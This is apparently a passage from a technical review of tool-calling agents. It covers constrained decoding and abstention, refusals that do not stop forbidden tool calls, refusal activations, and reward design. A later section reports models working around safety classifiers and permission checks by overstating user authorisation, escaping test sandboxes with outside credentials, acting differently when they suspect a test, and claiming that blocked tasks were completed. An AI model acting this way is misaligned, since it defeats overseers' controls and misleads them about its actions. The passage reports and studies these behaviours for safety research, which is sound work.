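Reddy and colleagues address this by letting the model write a free draft and applying the mask only to the final version, which the model writes with the draft in view. The draft contains the model's reasoning and makes the required format more probable under the model. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four datasets. Ray summarizes the same advice as "reason free, constrain late". A model that reasons at length before each call may already get much of this benefit if the developer applies the mask only to the call.

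### Declining when "None" is on the list

A closed list of tools puts abstention at particular risk, because a model has many ways to decline in prose and at most one on the list. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured the effect on 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool choice. Each request came in two versions, one with a suitable tool among ten candidates and one with ten unsuitable candidates. The right answer to the version without a suitable tool was "None", and the prompt told the model so. Lee ran three sizes of the Qwen3 model in English and Korean and generated answers from the same prompt under three conditions:

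- free generation of up to 256 tokens
- generation that stops at the end of the first line
- a one-line answer from a closed list of the ten names plus "None"

The middle condition is there because a grammar does two jobs. It limits which words the model can use, and it also fixes where the answer ends. A plain comparison of free and constrained output mixes the two effects. If $a$ stands for the percentage of correct abstentions, Lee's three differences are

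$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = a_{\text{short}} - a_{\text{free}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mask}} = a_{\text{list}} - a_{\text{short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{total}} = a_{\text{list}} - a_{\text{free}}$$

and the total is the sum of the other two.

| Model and language | Free | Short | List | Length effect | Mask effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
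| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

In Korean, the smallest model abstained correctly on 128 of the 200 requests when its output was unconstrained. Stopping it after one line reduced that to 88, and the closed list brought it back to 127, making up for nearly all of the loss. A researcher who compared the list only with free output would wrongly conclude that the grammar did nothing, and one who compared it only with the one-line answers would wrongly conclude that the grammar had made the model much better at declining.

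In English, the same model lost almost half of its correct abstentions, even though "None" was always on the list. The total effect was clearly negative in four of the six rows and clearly positive in none. But when a suitable tool existed, the list improved the choice of tool in all six cases. Averaged over both versions of the requests, accuracy rose by 7.7 points. The list also made the two smaller models readier to act, which helps when a tool is needed but made them 17 to 24 points more likely to name a tool when none fitted.

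Lee found 698 cases in which an abstention was wrong in the one-line condition and right with the list. In 545 of these, the one-line output contained no readable answer. None of the 698 was a right decision that lost the mark only because of the scorer's rule about word order. Lee concludes that the grammar makes output readable but does not change the model's judgment.

That conclusion best fits the smallest model's Korean results, where 325 of the 330 repaired answers had been unreadable. In the other five rows, 220 of the 368 repaired answers had been unreadable, so in the remaining 40% the list replaced a readable wrong answer with the right one. The list also broke more abstentions than it repaired. Lee's accuracy figures imply that about 1,180 correct abstentions became wrong when the list was used. These counts include five runs of each request at settings that mostly give the same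 answer, so there are far fewer distinct cases.

The result also depends on what counts as abstaining. Lee's scorer looks for the word "None", so an unreadable answer counts as a failure. Verma's parser treated any output without a readable call as an abstention. Verma had to exclude a fourth model because the parser could not read its call format and scored it 97.5% for abstention. Under Verma's rule, most of Lee's 545 unreadable answers would probably have counted as correct before the list was applied. In a live system, an unreadable answer has the same immediate effect as declining, because no tool runs. But the software can't distinguish declining from a failed attempt to write a call, and it may retry until it gets one.

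The distortion described above explains part of the loss. In an analysis Lee calls exploratory, the penalty barely changed with the blocked share of probability until that share reached about 0.48, then rose steeply. But for the smallest model, the blocked share did not reliably predict which abstentions the list would break. Lee also predicted that Korean would lose more abstentions than English, but it did not. The test used the benchmark's prompt as raw text. The two larger models abstained more accurately in the usual chat format, so the test's exact percentages may not carry over to a deployed product.

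### A JSON rule that removes the tool call

A grammar can also block an action entirely, without the developer intending it. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) noticed that an agent in a production system stopped looking things up once its replies had to follow a JSON schema. They tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, on tasks that needed outside information. Every session included a tool call when only tools were enabled, but none did when the JSON schema was also enforced. Neither simpler schemas nor a setting that requires a tool call helped.

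This happens because Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, while a JSON object has to start with a brace. When the mask enforces JSON on the whole reply, it blocks the tag, so the model cannot begin a call. Further training made no difference, even with 6,000 examples, because the mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Li and colleagues traced this mechanism for the Qwen format in one serving program, so it is only a probable explanation for the other model families.

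The models still had to fill in the JSON, and some of what they wrote was misleading. One reply contained only empty lists. Another gave a buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". Some included the field `"need_search": true` because JSON was the only format left for requesting a search, but no software acted on that field. An overseer reading the logs might conclude that the model had chosen to skip the research, when it had no way to do it. Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by running the model twice, first with tools and no JSON rule, then with the rule and no tools.

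### Declining, asking and escalating as expressions

Whoever writes the grammar for an agent's actions therefore also decides what restraint it can show. If the hotel's agent must always choose a function, the list could include three that change no booking:

```json
{ "enum": ["cancel_booking", "ask_customer", "refer_to_staff", "no_action"] }
```

If a customer asks to cancel a Lisbon booking and has two, the agent should call `ask_customer`. If a customer asks to cancel a colleague's booking, it should call `refer_to_staff`, because it can't tell whether the colleague agrees. With only `cancel_booking` and `no_action` available, the agent would have to guess in the first case, and nobody would look into the colleague's booking in the second. Both `ask_customer` and `refer_to_staff` also need arguments, such as the question to ask, so that the person who receives the message knows what is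 unclear.

A model needs the option to abstain or ask first, but it may not use it. Lee's models abstained less often even with "None" on the list. In Verma's tests, Mistral-7B called a function on 54% of the requests that no function could answer, while Qwen3-8B did so on 8.5%. The two models were almost equally accurate on ordinary calls, so testing only those would not have revealed the difference. The Melbourne gym agent could message its user over WhatsApp at any time, but by its own account it cancelled a stranger's place before telling the user.

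Wording also matters, because a mask allows only the exact strings on the list. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that a closed list cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on requests with no suitable tool from 83.6% to 60.9%. Adapting the tool descriptions to the model reduced the harm. A developer can also let the model write ordinary prose and start masking only once it begins a call. A reply such as "I can't look that up" then keeps its full probability, but the application has to handle both prose and tool calls.

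Giving an agent ways to hold back creates the risk that it will use them too often. An agent that refers every request to staff never cancels the wrong booking, but it also never completes a request itself. Lee reports abstention and tool selection side by side because a model that always answered "None" would score 100% on abstention and zero on tool selection. Asking and escalating need the same paired tests, with some requests that are clear enough to act on and some that are not, but none of these experiments included such tests. Training would also have to reward the model for making no call when that is the right choice.

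### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) has the best results on newer commercial models, covering reasoning in science, mathematics and logic. With JSON enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average than in free text. GPT-5.4-nano lost 2 points in science but gained in mathematics and logic, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 9 points in logic. Enforcing other formats could be much worse. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics when it had to write XML.

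Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss in the open-weight models to the instruction to use a format, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and only 1.6 points to the decoder. Verma found the reverse on three models, where asking for JSON did little harm and enforcing it lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. The two studies used different models and problems, so a developer would have to measure both effects on the model they plan to use.

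These commercial models are the smaller and cheaper members of their families, and the tests did not involve tool calls. In the production tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools under the JSON rule that stopped the open-weight models from doing so. The conflict is therefore avoidable, but the reason may be how OpenAI's software combines the two formats more than the model's ability. None of the tests here measured how often a leading model of late 2026 gives up a correct abstention when it is restricted to a closed list.

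A more capable model will probably put more probability on the right allowed answer, which would reduce the distortion and the losses that Ray and Lee measured. This would not help when the right answer is to decline and the grammar has no way to express that, because the mask would block declining however likely the model made it.

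## Whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls

Even when a grammar lets an agent decline, the agent must learn which requests to decline. Developers have mostly trained refusals on prose. People or other models score written answers, and the language model learns to write "I can't help with that" when a request is harmful. An agent must also refuse in its tool calls, which means not writing the harmful call.

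A written refusal does not stop a tool call from running. If a customer asked the hotel's agent to cancel a colleague's booking, the agent could write "I can't cancel another guest's stay" and still include a valid `cancel_booking` call with the colleague's booking number. The application would show the customer the refusal and execute the call. In 2026 several research teams measured how often models do something like this, mostly with requests for private records that the user has no right to see. These tests differ from the abstention tests above, where no tool suited the request, because the agent has a suitable tool and should not use it.

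### A refusal and a forbidden call in one conversation

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time as assistants in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools. The final dataset has 17,420 conversations, of which about 13,500 contain a harmful request and about 3,900 a legitimate one. To determine whether a tool call was forbidden, a program applied a true-or-false test, called a predicate, to it.

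Their main measure, GAP, counts conversations in which the model refuses in text but also attempts a forbidden call. If $F(x)$ is the set of forbidden calls attempted in conversation $x$, then

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{refusal}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{private}(x) \wedge F(x) \neq \varnothing$$

Here $\text{refusal}(x)$ is true if the final reply contains a refusal, and $\text{private}(x)$ is true if that reply reveals private data that the experimenters planted. In one case the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had called tools to query and export clinical data.

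With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), GPT-5.2 did this on 21% of the harmful requests, and the other five models did it on 2% to 8%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses scores zero. GLM-4.7 scored 7%, but on 57% of the requests it made a forbidden call and then revealed private data.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text replies in 266 conversations but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), so an overseer who read only the replies would have missed those attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7% of refusals came with a forbidden call.

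Separate rates for refusal and harm don't show how often an agent refuses in text and does harm in the same run. If an agent refuses in half of its runs and does harm in half, these may be the same runs or entirely different ones. The refusal scorer in AgentHarm, a widely used benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, checks only the text of the messages. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the scorer counts a run as refused if any message is a refusal, even if the agent also made tool calls.

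GAP has its own weakness, because Cartagena and Teixeira identify refusals from the final reply, after all the calls have finished. In some of their cases, the agent may therefore have looked up a record, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. A late refusal still gives the patient or client some protection if the call only read data, but none if the call cancelled a booking.

Timing does not explain every case, because a model can refuse and call a tool in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a harmful request, a web address and a tool to fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing in the same turn, before it had seen the page. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page is a mild action, however.

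GAP's simulated tools also make it easy to break the rules. In four of the six domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, whatever its arguments. A legal assistant that opened a case file to check whether it was confidential would fail. The tools return everything they hold to any caller, while a real system might require a login or refuse. GAP therefore measures what models attempt better than it measures how much harm would follow. The predicates flagged only 3.8% of conversations with legitimate requests, though the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 was 14.2%.

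The method of detecting refusals matters less. Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by searching for text patterns such as "I cannot", and the results matched a model judge's labels 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 mismatches, the pattern search missed a refusal that the judge detected, so the published GAP rates are probably slightly too low.

### What system prompts and blocked calls changed

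Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt added that the model should check that an action is authorised before calling a tool, and explain its refusal if the request seemed to violate privacy rules. The third told the model to call the relevant tools before responding. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each model attempted no forbidden call.

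| Model | Neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety prompt improved every model's results by 15 to 42 percentage points, but in 219 conversations with that prompt, a model refused in text and still attempted a forbidden call. Nearly half of these conversations were in the legal domain. A developer who tests an agent under one system prompt and deploys it under another could badly misjudge its safety.

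Much of Claude's lead comes from making fewer calls. Under the neutral prompt, it called no tool in 74% of these conversations, and a conversation without calls is safe by definition. Among conversations with at least one call, only 24% of Claude's had no forbidden calls, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. Claude's restraint still has value, since making no call is usually the right response to these requests. The percentages are low for all six models partly because the rule about reading data is strict.

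DeepSeek's odd result has the same cause. The prompt that encouraged tool use made it use tools less, raising the share of its conversations without any tool call from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this effect.

In a third of the runs, a policy gate (software outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed call) stopped the forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, the gate reduced the share of conversations that leaked private data by 6 percentage points for Claude and by as much as 31 for GLM. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the gate as without it. No model's rate of attempts changed by more than 4.5 points, though the test was too small to detect changes below about 10. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that a gate blocks forbidden calls without making models less likely to attempt them.

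Their measure could hardly have detected deterrence. A model learned about the gate only when the gate blocked a call, and by then that one attempt had already marked the conversation as unsafe. To test for deterrence, they would have to count further attempts after the first blocked one. They have only preliminary observations of this, in which some models stop, while others try different tools or report that they completed a task the gate had blocked.

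Some models may also rely on access controls that do not exist. In one conversation, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that the user was trying to get around its safety rules, and it resolved not to help. It then decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four production secrets, including a database password. An access control happened to be running and blocked the calls. The Melbourne gym's booking system had no such control on cancellations.

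### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares a model's text and tool calls within one conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares separate conversations to test whether a model that refuses a request in plain chat also avoids carrying it out when it has tools. Its 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half benign, cover finance, healthcare, education and law. They form matched triples, with one version for plain chat, one for ordinary tool use and one for tool use with more pressure in the wording. The results below are for the ordinary tool-use version.

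Each domain has five tools, and each tool has one predicate that defines a forbidden action, which makes 20 in all. In simplified form, the predicate for a tool that retrieves patient records might read:

```python
def exposes_health_data(call):
    return (call.name == "retrieve_patient_record"
            and call.arguments.get("include_phi") is True)
```

One predicate checks for `include_phi`, the argument used to request protected health information. Others check for a missing approval, private data sent to an unapproved recipient, or words such as "evade" in the arguments. Because the predicates check the arguments, they don't automatically forbid a simple look-up, whereas GAP mostly does. They flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools.

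A predicate of this kind can still test only what the call contains. The approval check rejects an empty ticket number or the value "skip_approval", but it would apparently accept a plausible number that the model had invented, so it only partly checks whether a call is authorised.

Gupta and colleagues call their main measure conditioned divergence. If $T_R$ is the set of harmful triples whose chat version the model refused, then

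$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number of triples in } T_R \text{ with an unsafe call when tools are available}}{\text{number of triples in } T_R}$$

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful triples (75.3%) in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. A model cannot lower this figure just by refusing more or less often in chat, because the numerator and denominator both exclude requests it did not refuse there.

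We can also use the published rates to work out how often each model made an unsafe call on those other requests.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, among refused | Unsafe call, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
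| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat, so some restraint carries over. For Llama the rate was less than half as high, but for Qwen it was only ten points lower. Comparing models by their chat refusals would therefore be misleading. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same number of requests in chat, but Qwen then made more than twice as many unsafe calls on those requests. Command R did best partly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

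Some replies contained both a refusal and the forbidden call. In one case, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma refused, citing privacy rules, and asked for the patient's number. In the same turn it called `retrieve_patient_record` with `include_phi` set to true and the patient number 12345, which the user had not given. The call fitted the schema, so a real hospital system might have found no such patient or returned the record of somebody unconnected with the request.

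Claude Opus 5 labelled the chat refusals in this study, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 97.4% of a sample of 538 labels. Two models from one company may share mistakes, but an error rate of a few percent could not produce Qwen's 52%. The predicates identify unsafe calls without a model's judgment.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more serious objection is that the prompts within a triple differ. The chat version never mentions tools, while the tool version asks for a specific one. Any change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance, so part of the divergence may come from the wording rather than the tools.

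Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these effects. They kept the text of each harmful request from AgentHarm the same and varied only the instructions and tools around it. First they added a system prompt that described the model as an agent, but gave it no tools. Then they made the tool schemas visible but told the model to answer in ordinary English. Finally they told it to make the tool call. The table shows the percentage of requests refused by four of the eight models, the two whose refusal rates dropped most overall and the two whose rates dropped least.

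| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in English | Told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

The agent prompt made little difference, but showing the tool schemas lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for prose. The schemas accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model. For these models, then, including the schema that defines valid calls also makes a harmful call more likely.

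A model judge decided whether a chat answer was a refusal, but once tools were present, a parser looked for the relevant calls instead. A model that gave harmful help in prose while the tools were visible would apparently count as refusing, which would make the measured drop in refusals too small. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may differ for agents that reason before each call, as many now do.

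### The refusal signal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly reached the words. Their own results limit how separate these processes can be, since a safety prompt written in plain English prevented many forbidden calls. They reached all six models through online interfaces, which did not let them look inside. Gupta and colleagues could, because they worked directly with the public weights of their five models. They worked as follows:

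1. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. They recorded these at the last position before the reply, for harmful and for benign chat prompts.
2. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction, $\hat r = (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) / \lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert$.
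3. For any other prompt, they measured how far its activations extend along this direction. The result is a single number, the refusal activation.
4. They compared this number between the chat version and the tool version of the same harmful request.

The refusal activation was lower with tools in four of the five models, while Llama's barely changed. In all five, a lower activation predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the first has the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

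A good predictor need not be a cause, so Gupta and colleagues reran the tool prompt with the refusal activation set to its value in the matching chat prompt. If the weaker activation were the only cause of the unsafe calls, this should have eliminated them.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | By a safer call | By no call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
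| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

Gemma was the only model in which most of the unsafe calls disappeared, and it had made only about 40 of them to begin with. In every model, the intervention worked mainly by suppressing the call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what it writes when it does act.

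Strengthening the signal further, to the highest setting that still gave coherent text, cut Qwen's unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on benign requests from 66% to 48%. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% and benign use held steady. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without a large loss of legitimate use or text quality.

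The tests also don't fully support the name "refusal direction". If the direction produced refusals, removing it should make a model refuse less. This happened in chat for Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusals rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. In those two models, the direction is better understood as a marker of harmful requests that also predicts unsafe calls.

Rodríguez and colleagues offer a possible reason why restoring the signal was not enough. In their eight models, the activations still separated harmful from benign requests well when tools were present. But at the same measured level of harm, a model was less likely to refuse if it had tools. The gap was widest for requests that registered as least harmful, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

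In other words, the threshold for refusing was higher. If this also holds for the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, restoring the signal to its chat level would still leave many requests below the higher threshold. Neither study shows where in training the difference arises.

### Training on written refusals

If safety training has mainly changed what models write, more training on text might do little to change their tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a small pilot on their seven models. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools or calls. They then measured how often the model called the page-fetching tool on 296 other harmful requests, and on benign requests to summarise the same pages. Before training, the models had called the tool on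 at least 95% of the benign requests.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | Calls on harmful requests, after | Calls on benign requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
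| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes and Mistral-Nemo, refusals learned in text carried over to tool calls, and the models still used the tool for legitimate requests. This is evidence that what a model learns in text is not completely separate from how it makes tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer benign ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began repeating tool-call tokens regardless of the request.

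A developer who looked only at harmful calls would have judged Granite and Mistral-7B the most successful. Even for a working model, a low rate of harmful calls can be misleading. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory on about 60% of them. A safety score for an agent therefore has to cover its text answers as well as its tool calls.

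The pilot used one training recipe and one random seed per model, so the failures may be due to the recipe. Nawal and colleagues suggest comparing this recipe with training on the decision to call the tool, and with a combination of the two. The tool could only read pages, so the result may not extend to tools that send messages or move money.

Another approach is to make refusal an action of its own, like the `no_action` and `refer_to_staff` options suggested for the hotel agent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a framework in which an agent reasons about safety as a separate step and can then choose to refuse. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, and they still completed 93% and 99% of the benign ones. The starting rate of zero may exaggerate the gain, because the original agents had no explicit way to refuse.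 The drop in GPT-4o's harm score from 0.31 to 0.07 is better evidence. MOSAIC added the refusal option and the safety reasoning together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Newer models and their system cards

The percentages in these studies may not hold for the leading models of December 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026, and several generations of commercial models have appeared since. The experiments on activations used open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

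Developers now report some agent tests separately from chat tests in the system cards they publish with new models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows why it is useful to test chat and tool use separately, since a developer could not have correctly inferred one result from the other. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it refused malicious requests about as often as they did when acting as a coding or computer-use agent.

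The same card describes failures that a refusal rate would not measure. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. They arose while the model was trying to finish the user's task, so there may have been no harmful request to refuse.

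Other tests score a model's actions directly, without relying on what it writes about its intentions. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping from it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement within a few months, but the test measures whether a model stays within its limits on a hard task, not whether it refuses a harmful one.

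Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Scoring tool calls instead of text does not remove this problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may also choose its calls differently.

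## Rewarding an agent for matching a reference call

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning need a program that scores each tool call. The most common method compares the model's call with a reference call, which is stored in a dataset as the correct answer to the request. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes this as the conventional setup and notes that no tool runs during training. An agent that handles bookings, for example, can be scored without a working booking system, and its mistakes don't cancel real reservations. But the dataset usually holds only one answer per request, so the score depends on how the person who wrote that answer interpreted the request.

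### Four ways of scoring the same call

Take the request to cancel the Lisbon booking and email a confirmation. The reference call is `cancel_booking` with the arguments B-1042 and "email".

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for a complete match and 0 for anything else. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, trained NVIDIA's Tool-N1 models this way. To earn the reward, the model must put its reasoning and its call inside the required tags, and the call must match the reference's tool name and all its argument values. As on the Berkeley leaderboard, the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

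A partial-credit reward scores the parts of a call separately. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give 1 point if the output has the required tags in the right order, then add a correctness score between −3 and 3. For a single reference call, the correctness score depends on three quantities:

- **Tool name:** the number of tool names that the output and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either.
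- **Argument names:** the same ratio for the names of the arguments.
- **Argument values:** the number of reference arguments whose values the model reproduced exactly.

The scorer adds these up to get $R$, divides by the highest possible sum $S_{\max}$, and rescales:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The cancellation has one tool name, one set of argument names and two values, so $S_{\max}$ is 4. A call that cancels Porto by mistake gets 3 of the 4 points. Its correctness score is therefore 1.5, and the format point brings the total to 2.5.

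A gated reward gives credit for the arguments only if the tool is right. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object that ToolRL's reward gives credit for correct arguments even when the tool is wrong, which makes the arguments meaningless. Their reward gives 0.4 for the correct tool name, then 0.3 if all the argument names match, then another 0.3 if all the values match too. *ToolSample* (2025) had already made credit for argument names depend on the tool name.

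The fourth reward comes from the communications company Dialpad. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, use the formula

$$r = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1e\bigr)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output parses as a list of calls, $n$ is the share of reference calls whose tool name the model matched, $a$ is the average share of correct argument values in the matched calls, and $e$ is the number of calls beyond those in the reference. If the output doesn't parse, the whole reward is 0. Each argument that the reference lacks also reduces that call's argument score by a quarter.

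The next table applies the four published formulas to the hotel example. The MATCH column leaves out a small term for correct tags.

| What the model does | Tool-N1 | ToolRL | MATCH | Dialpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels Lisbon, confirms by email | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels Lisbon, confirms by text message | 0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Cancels Porto, confirms by email | 0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Cancels Lisbon, then Porto as well | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
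| Calls `confirm_booking` with the reference's arguments | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Looks up the customer's bookings first | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Asks the customer a question | 0 | −3 | below 0 | 0 |

The `confirm_booking` row shows the fault that gating corrects. Under ToolRL's formula, confirming the Lisbon booking scores the same as cancelling it with the wrong kind of notification. In the row above, a second, unwanted cancellation lowers the score little or not at all under the three rewards that give partial credit.

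### Four answers to an unclear request

Now suppose the same customer writes only "Cancel my hotel booking and email me a confirmation." The customer has two bookings, so a careful agent would ask which one they mean, but the dataset's reference is still the Lisbon call.

The four answers below are invented for illustration and do not come from the Dialpad study. Each of the two Porto cancellations has one of two argument values correct, so its reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The four rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.375, which give the GRPO scores in the third column.

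| Answer | Dialpad reward | GRPO score | All-or-nothing reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels Lisbon | 1.00 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Cancels Porto | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cancels Porto | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Asks which booking | 0.00 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, training makes the Porto cancellation more likely and the question much less likely. The all-or-nothing reward discourages both equally. The question gets zero on the assumption that plain text fails to parse as a list of calls. If the parser read it as an empty list, the question would get 0.2 and its GRPO score would still be about −1.62.

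GRPO scores each call relative to the others in its group, so partial credit doesn't always reinforce cancelling the wrong booking. In a group with three Lisbon cancellations and one Porto cancellation, the Porto call would score −1.73. If the request names Lisbon, the model can learn to cancel that booking, and the wrong call then falls below the group average. An unclear request doesn't give the model the information it needs to learn this.

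The all-or-nothing reward also favours guessing in the long run. Let $p$ be the chance that a guess matches the reference, and let a wrong call earn $w$. A guess then earns $p + (1-p)w$ on average, so a question is the better choice only if its reward $q$ satisfies

$$q > p + (1-p)\,w$$

If two bookings are equally likely to be the right one, an agent that guesses which to cancel averages 0.875 under the Dialpad formula and 0.5 under the all-or-nothing reward. An agent that asks gets 0 under both. If a wrong cancellation scored $w = -1$, guessing would average 0, and any positive reward for asking would make asking the better choice.

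### Datasets in which no call is the right answer

A model can still earn credit for asking a question when the correct answer in the dataset is to make no call. The Dialpad reward is then 1 for any reply without a call and 0 for any call. It doesn't depend on the reply's content, so a useful question earns the same as a false statement that the booking is already cancelled.

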